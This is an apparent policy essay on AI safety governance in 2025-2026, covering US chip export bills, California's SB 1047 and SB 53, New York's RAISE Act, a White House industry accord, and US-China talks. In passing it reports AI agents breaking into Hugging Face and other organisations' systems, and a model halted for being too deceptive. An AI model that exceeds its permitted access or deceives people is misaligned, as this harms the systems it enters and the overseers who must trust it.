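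Advocates had very strong allies in the secretaries of state and the treasury, but one conversation still undid months of their planning. Working through officials is risky when the policy depends on a president's discretion, because the last person to speak to him may have more influence than everyone who drafted the plan.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Nvidia had asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed conditions for these sales, then passed their views to American officials. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result.

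Both sides of this dispute talked about national security. In January Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was promoting the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip sales. The conservative activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage", and David Sacks endorsed a post claiming it would limit Trump's authority. Mast replied that the critics were repeating Nvidia's talking points. Huang argued that America was better off keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and Lutnick saw merit in that argument.

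The balance changed in the autumn. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a business associate of Huang's a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies that she is a spy. Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms of any restrictions before January.

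Three bills were ready when this happened. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained all of them on 11 November. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do after the latest changes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
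- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way of monitoring where they end up.
- The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose controls that reach foreign companies. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still do it with American permission.

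Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the measures in the defence bill on 3 December. He was the last legislator whose consent the negotiators needed. By 5 December the White House had signalled support for some of the measures, but Congress still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects Trump to sign because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who had also signed the May letter on testing models, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

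Even if all three pass, the hawks will not have fully reversed their 2025 defeat. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban as Eastland describes it would not by itself stop H200 sales. Nvidia says it has halted those sales. Trump already says that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so the ban would mainly prevent him or a successor from changing that policy.

The second attempt has gone much further because the scandal discredited Banks and Warren's main opponent and the election weakened the president who had protected him. Broader support doesn't explain the difference, since Banks and Warren led a bipartisan effort and faced Nvidia both times. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* makes much the same point, noting that the hawks had lost for two years before this. Their earlier work still mattered, because they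 had written bills and found a law to attach them to before the scandal broke.

Controls may also do less than their supporters hope. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting for strict export rules on satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that China's Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This is a serious objection, though the figures don't show how much Huawei would have grown if Chinese customers had been free to buy American chips.

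Safety advocates face a further difficulty because none of the three bills requires an American developer to test a model or delay its release. A larger lead over China could make it easier to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but it could equally encourage companies to use the extra time to build faster.

### What security language does to the case for rules

In securitisation, leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and get others to accept emergency measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. Advocates who raise AI with security officials are in effect asking them to treat it this way. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that this language of threat has mostly served people who want fewer rules.

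Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their view that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this view depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation a great deal, but he argues that clear ones can encourage investment. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but he argues that dangerous capabilities soon spread to its enemies.

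Warnings about AI can also end up supporting the race to build it. Abiri cites Dario Amodei's testimony to Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A legislator could easily conclude from this that the government should help American companies move faster.

Trump's decision to pull the May draft is good evidence for Abiri's argument, since worries about China led directly to a weaker order. But security concerns raised by Mythos are also why there was an order at all, which counts against him. His Chinese example is mixed as well. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept compulsory security assessments and algorithm filings, and Congress has required nothing comparable of American developers.

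The events of 2026 suggest a somewhat different problem, which is that security language encourages officials to use their own discretion instead of following published rules. The Commerce Department could shut down Fable without public explanation or court approval. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such power to give his own party early access to a new model, or to favour a company in which his family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, similarly fears that if a company can't earn revenue until the White House approves its product, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

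Supporters of the security route argue, with good reason, that any serious law would need much of what these officials are building. A regulator can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities unless it can measure them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes this argument about the June order. Despite its disclaimers, the order sets up a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which the center considers a stronger basis for review than Biden's order provided. Avoiding security officials also wouldn't have restrained them, since they already had the powers they used against Anthropic.

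The work can also be less secretive and still be useful. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could likewise publish which capabilities trigger a review and how long it may take, while keeping the tests secret. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

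This answer is more convincing about testing than about the rules that should follow from it. The benchmark would have to cover biology and loss of control before it could support the kind of law that safety advocates want, and Congress would have to write that law. The administration has little incentive to ask for one, because it has already privately asked a company to delay a release and the company did so. A statute like the one Anthropic described would require the administration to give reasons.

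## Bargaining with AI companies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline, then got promises from the company in return for restoring them. Safety advocates have no such power, so to get anything from an AI company they have to offer it something or convince it that the alternative will be worse.

### What each side can offer

Companies know what their unreleased models can do and what has gone wrong in testing, and outsiders often find out only if a company tells them. Companies can also stop fighting a bill, and once a rule is in force, they can make it work or do only the minimum the law requires, which matters when the rule calls for judgement about risk.

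In return, AI companies usually want uniform rules and less exposure to fines and lawsuits. OpenAI asks for uniform rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of the blueprint's proposals as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

Some companies may also want protection from competitors. Such a company is likely to prefer a bill that smaller firms can't afford to comply with, whereas one that wants low compliance costs is likely to lobby to weaken the bill. A company's lobbying is therefore some evidence of its motives.

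### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California is the best place to see what is lost in a bargain, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both a strict bill that failed and a milder one that became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He convened a group of experts, Wiener drafted SB 53 around their recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

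| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Duties | A safety protocol before training, a means of shutdown, risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
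| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Liability | The state could sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care | The state can sue over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a broken framework |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
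| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general sues |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic was cautiously favourable after amendments | Anthropic supported it; trade associations opposed it |

The biggest loss was SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer that assesses a model, publishes a summary and follows its own framework can release the model even if the state considers it dangerous. SB 53's fines are also smaller. SB 1047 covered only models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, so its top fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, though it applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

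In exchange, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) made companies' safety promises enforceable by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

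Companies also got somewhat more uniform rules. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard at least as strict, if state officials approve one. The act doesn't protect companies from ordinary lawsuits, because it leaves all other legal remedies in place.

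### What changed in the last two months

SB 53 was stricter in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly committee wanted developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The committee had also proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, which rose to $500 million in the final law. The July bill required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but the final law has them send confidential summaries to the state.

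One change instead broadened the definition of a catastrophe. The July bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the first part from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A smaller edit may have mattered more. The July version covered a developer's loss of control of a model if it caused death, injury or damage to property rights, but the final version left out property. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Hindustan Times reports that the law didn't apply because the agents were in an evaluation designed to elicit bad behaviour. The law excludes deception during such evaluations, but it doesn't exclude loss of control. If the break-in damaged Hugging Face's property, the July wording might have covered it.

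These concessions did not end the industry's opposition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups as opponents that September. It named no frontier developer on either side, although Anthropic supported the law. Companies can oppose a bill through trade associations without being named, so the other developers' absence doesn't mean they were neutral.

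The concessions seem to have mattered mainly because they answered the objections of Newsom, the sceptic whose signature Wiener needed. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before the Assembly added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, so that vote isn't evidence that everyone accepted those duties. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53.

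New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. The amendments also added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The Hindustan Times article attributes the weakening of both states' laws partly to company-backed political funds such as Leading the Future.

California's compromise probably made New York's harder to avoid. Once one large state had passed a law, companies could ask a second state to match it and present this as a request for consistency. Advocates who accept a modest first law should expect it to become the template for the next one. They can still improve on it, as New York did with a shorter deadline, but each time they will have to overcome the argument for uniformity.

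### The promises of 2023 and 2026

Companies have also bargained with the White House, giving promises instead of accepting laws. Sanger (2026) finds that the accord Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the commitments Joe Biden obtained in July 2023 share a central idea, that the companies would monitor themselves because rules couldn't keep up with the technology.

| | July 2023 commitments | White House Accord, September 2026 |
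|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI |
| Wording | Eight principles, with a more specific list of commitments | One page, mostly on what each company "should" do |
| Outside checks | Internal and external testing for a list of risks | An independent auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
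| Deadlines | Companies to start at once, with no dates for results | None at signing, first dates announced in December |
| Enforcement | None of its own, but an executive order followed in October | None of its own |

Under the Accord, companies should have "four layers of controls and audits" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team and then an outsider check that the monitoring works, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing any problems found.

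Sanger thinks the Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The clause on outsiders, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is weaker because it mentions a partnership with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't require the outsider to work inside the company or publish anything.

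The companies had a large part in writing these terms. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the House speaker, at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, came to the White House lunch but didn't sign.

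Some signatories had asked for more only weeks earlier. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development, compulsory audits and permanent evaluators inside every frontier laboratory, and that Musk had publicly agreed with him. The Accord doesn't mention slowing down. A text that six rivals and Trump could all sign within a week was likely to reflect the position of the signatory who wanted the least.

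On 3 December the White House said each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

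These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract.

### Whether anyone can enforce a promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, applies a stricter standard in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When CFIUS imposes conditions on a company, the law requires them to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The official would have cut the words "believe" and "should", which the Accord uses to introduce the four layers, because nobody can prove that a company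 has broken a belief.

CFIUS also has leverage, since the company wants its investment approved. At the September lunch, Trump had already said he opposed new rules, so the companies had little to gain by offering more.

Consumer-protection law may still give some of these promises legal force. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued this about the commitments companies made to the Biden administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even a voluntary one. For example, it brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy principles for European data. The FTC judges the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer, so careful wording gives companies only limited protection. States have nearly identical powers.

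This argument is sound for specific promises but weak for most of the Accord. The December dates are specific, but the White House published them, and a case would be easier to bring if the company had repeated them to its own customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would also have to want to bring one, and he helps lead the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Baker Botts reports that he is already investigating AI companies for possible deceptive practices after this year's hacking incidents, so he is at least willing to use consumer law against them. If the FTC did not sue, a state attorney general could.

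Enforcing promises also gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less, and their lawyers will advise them to do so. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the company still decides how much to commit to on each.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Steve Bannon made this charge when he complained that AI companies want "a moat, a cartel", and Ferguson has also warned about a moat. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies the charge to the Accord, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. If that happened, the signatories would have written the rules and complied before anyone else had to, and smaller developers would have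 to pay to build what the large ones already had.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in 1983, using American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a rule, while the bootleggers have the money and the motive to influence its details. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even meet. DuPont and the environmentalists at Montreal fit the pattern well.

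If frontier safety rules protected large AI companies from competition, the largest companies would be expected to support them, and the rules would be expected to cost smaller rivals more. The first prediction failed for SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Anthropic is the only large company that might have backed the bill for commercial gain, and it came to support the bill only after legislators had softened it.

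SB 53 fails the second test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is poorly suited to protecting incumbents from start-ups. It may have helped Anthropic against other large companies, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and some competitors did less. But safety advocates also want careless developers to have to do what careful ones already do. The theory therefore can't be used to separate commercial motives from safety motives, though the difference may not matter when judging the law.

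The Accord is harder to classify. It imposes nothing on companies that haven't signed, so for now it can't keep them out of the market. Some critics call it both toothless and a moat, but it could shut out competitors only if it became law, and even then the effect would depend on whether Congress exempted small developers, as California did. AI Central also claims that every signatory already has all four layers. If so, it is odd that the companies needed until the end of December to form internal teams.

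In the California cases, companies used their influence mainly to get weaker rules for themselves. This is still a kind of capture, but it needs a different remedy from rules that shield large companies from smaller competitors. Checking a bill for size thresholds helps address the concern about competition, while comparing drafts shows which requirements were removed, such as the audits in SB 53.

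The closest match to Yandle's theory comes from child safety. In spring 2026 Transformer reported that some child-safety groups had left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realised that OpenAI was funding it. OpenAI was paying for a campaign whose moral authority came from its partners. The theory would also require OpenAI to have got a rule that favoured it over its competitors, which this case doesn't prove.

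The episode shows that company money can ruin a mixed coalition's value as a sign of broad support. If one company pays for the coalition, a legislator who hears from several of its members may be hearing from only one interest. The groups that left evidently thought the connection to the company would hurt them, and their departure gave opponents a reason to doubt the groups that stayed.

Transformer reported that Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology and supported SB 53, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on children's AI safety. Money from three rivals would make the institute less dependent on any one of them, but it would still depend on the industry whose products it studied. If a coalition declared its donors at the start, partners could consider that conflict of interest before publicly supporting it, though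 the conflict would remain.

### The case for keeping companies involved

Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour by frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Sanger points out that nearly all such discoveries came after the event. Late disclosure is still better than none, and a company that expects only punishment has less reason to look for problems or admit them.

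Voluntary promises can also make it easier to pass a law. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and the sponsors of SB 53 told legislators that the bill required little more. The final law cites developers' uneven reporting as a reason to make reporting compulsory. A company can't easily argue that its own published policy is an intolerable burden. Likewise, a legislator who wants compulsory audits in 2027 can now cite a document signed by Trump and by six chief executives or presidents of AI and chip companies.

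However, a promise can also take the place of a law. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that Biden's staff knew pledges wouldn't be enough, which is why an executive order followed. In 2026 the signatories disagree with the administration's allies about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated the job as done. The 2023 commitments led to further action because Biden wanted more than pledges, and Trump has shown little sign of wanting more.

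Companies sometimes act on safety concerns when no rule requires it. In late September OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was too deceptive. The same week, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. Anyone who relies on a company's judgement relies on it for both kinds of decision.

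Pressure changes a company's stance on safety bills more than goodwill does. Advocates offered OpenAI concessions in 2025 without getting its support. AI Central reports that the company dropped its opposition to California's safety bills in September 2026. By then its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and federal investigators were looking into the company. The best time to bargain is therefore probably after an incident and before the company's bargaining position improves, so it helps to have a draft ready.

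Even without a new law, advocates could now ask the Accord's signatories to put their promise of an independent audit into the frameworks required by SB 53. The law already requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to follow what they have written, so California could fine any signatory it covers for breaking the promise. This would restore, company by company, part of the audit duty that legislators removed in 2025. A company that intends to keep its promise would give up very little by agreeing.

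## Bringing in reluctant and rival governments

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it can do little about a dangerous model that a company builds and runs in China. Advocates therefore also want agreements between governments, especially between the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. Donald Trump rejects global rules, while China says it wants them but has not had to show how strict a rule it would accept.

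### Why wider agreements tend to be weaker

No government has to sign an international agreement, so one that everyone signs can be only as strict as the least willing government will accept. The others can agree on stricter terms without that government, but the terms then don't cover its companies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States builds 70% of frontier models and would accept rules no stricter than 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. China builds 20% and would accept rules up to 3, while all other countries together build 10% and would accept rules up to 8. Multiplying a rule's strictness by the share of models it covers gives a crude measure of protection.

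| Who agrees | Strictness | Models covered | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| China and the willing states | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| The willing states alone | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| The willing states, whose rules also reach half of American models | 8 | 45% | 3.6 |

With these numbers, which states sign makes little difference compared with whether the willing states can make foreign companies follow their rules, for example as a condition of selling to their citizens. However, the measure overstates how effective small groups of states would be, because one unregulated model could cause a catastrophe that spreads everywhere.

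The Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, illustrates the trade-off between participation and coverage. The United States helped to negotiate it but wanted it to cover only public bodies. The final text lets each government choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. The Biden administration signed it, but private companies and national security are the two areas that matter most for frontier models.

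### From Bletchley to Delhi

In 2023, Rishi Sunak invited China to his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. British newspapers had just reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

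China joined the first day of the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of allied governments met AI companies without China and agreed that governments should help test new models.

| Text | Who supported it | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks together and keep meeting |
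| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Ten allied countries, the EU and leading developers, without China | Let governments help test models before and after release |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu | Publish a safety framework, and stop if they can't keep a model's risks below their own limits |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards shared risk thresholds |
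| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the US or Britain | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | Support voluntary projects, mostly on access to AI |

None of these texts was legally binding, so they differ little in strictness. The two with definite commitments, on testing and on safety frameworks, came from small groups, which fits the theory. The Paris statement fits less well, because it contained almost no commitments and Britain and the United States still didn't sign it. Britain wanted a stronger text, complaining that this one was vague about global governance and said too little about national security. The United States wanted even less in it, and Vice-President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

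The Seoul commitments had the most effect. A Chinese company signed them even though its government did not join the ministers' statement. Several companies missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and nobody could penalise them. But most of the large American developers met the deadline, which made California's SB 53 easier to defend a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul, so the summit spread an existing practice.

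Leicht attributes the Bletchley and Seoul summits to safety advocates' early access to Sunak. After the Paris summit, he wrote that governments had given up on turning those successes into a lasting consensus. The next two hosts, France and India, were less interested in catastrophic risk and called their meetings the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

In February 2026 the United States also refused to support that year's international scientific report on AI safety, a project that began at Bletchley, according to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (Franklin, 2026). The United States signed the Delhi declaration the same month. So the summits had regained American participation, but with a text that left out the main disagreement.

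### What Britain's new label changed

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its technical staff and its research on losing control of AI systems.

In support of such a change, a reader of Leicht's essay argued that "safety" is about the harm we might do to others, while "security" is about what others might do to us, and that only the second concern would persuade governments to cooperate. Britain changed its agenda as well as the name, as Leicht thought a rebrand required, but it gave up work that the Trump administration disliked and that was never central to preventing catastrophe.

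That was a small concession, and cooperation with the Americans continued. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that provided for their institutes to work together. But by then Washington had renamed its own institute and had its own reasons to test models for security risks, so it might have agreed anyway. The concession didn't win American support for international rules.

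### What unofficial scientific talks contributed

Chinese and Western scientists kept talking to each other during a period when their governments mostly did not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

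Two months later, in Seoul, companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The promise resembles the scientists' idea, but some developers were already using such limits, so the timing is weak evidence that the scientists influenced it. Their clearest achievement is the text itself, which showed that prominent experts from both countries could name the same dangers.

Unofficial talks on military AI go back further. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue in 2019. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks may have helped by giving former officials and scholars years to discuss such limits, but there is little evidence that they influenced either leader.

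Around the time of the Paris summit, China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body for foreign institutes to deal with. Franklin considers this a sign that Beijing is prepared to engage seriously. The association at least gives British or Singaporean testers a counterpart for technical talks, though it can't commit the Chinese government to a rule.

### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

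The United States and China began official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. There was no formal follow-up until Trump visited Beijing two years later. During that visit, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then worked on a more specific measure in talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced the result late on 25 September: the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that only the Americans used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred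 name for AI.

Both sides can want such a channel without trusting each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, and neither side would have to slow its research or open its laboratories. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments hadn't explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each would tell the other.

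The hotline also depends on what each government knows. No federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents to the federal government, and California's law sends reports to a state emergency office. If a company didn't disclose an incident, American officials might have nothing to pass on, so a stricter American reporting rule would make the hotline more useful.

Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost immediately. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He said a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to the other side. This position is consistent with the hotline, which gives away no technology, but it rules out joint safety research and probably any inspection of American laboratories.

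Bessent went a little further than Trump on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help both sides find dangerous behaviour, but a detailed test can also reveal what its designers' models can do, so the talks may become harder as the exchange becomes more detailed and useful.

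Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which is broader than the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still had to decide which operations it covered and how much human involvement was enough. An officer who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets in an hour is involved but may not be exercising much judgement.

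At the same summit, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 in Miami in December. Ordinary military talks between the two countries suggest that the details may be slow to follow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed with one another.

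### Starting with what rivals want

Some advocates would begin with narrow measures that Washington and Beijing each want for their own protection. This approach has the better record with those two governments. Between May and November 2026 it produced a dialogue, a promised hotline and a spoken understanding on military AI, even though President Trump calls the danger a hoax. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that it has not gone further because both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

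Concern about AI may not fully explain the September agreement, which was part of a package that also covered tariffs. Both leaders also wanted a calmer relationship, and the results could suffer if relations worsen. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two countries still disagree about chip export controls.

Narrow agreements also haven't yet led to wider ones. Officials who exchange warnings may build the trust they need for tougher commitments, as supporters expect. But a hotline lets one government warn another about an incident without requiring developers to prevent it, and leaders can point to it when asked why they haven't done more.

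### Starting with the willing

Other advocates want willing governments to write stricter rules first. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the call's main demands: compulsory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible UN institution to set standards and verify compliance.

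The call is the strictest statement that so many leaders have signed, but it is not binding and doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger action. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than build it. It adds that many analysts expect a standards body to achieve little without American and Chinese support.

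France and Britain are open to common rules. At a UN Security Council meeting two days later, the French foreign minister asked for an international framework, and the British foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador also called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, while Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator. China's position is encouraging, but China risks little by supporting a UN framework that the United States is certain to block.

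Franklin argues that these "middle powers" don't need to wait, because they can require every developer operating in their territory to follow their rules. The European Union's AI Act has done this since August 2025. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for complying with these duties, although their own government opposes global regulation. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the act.

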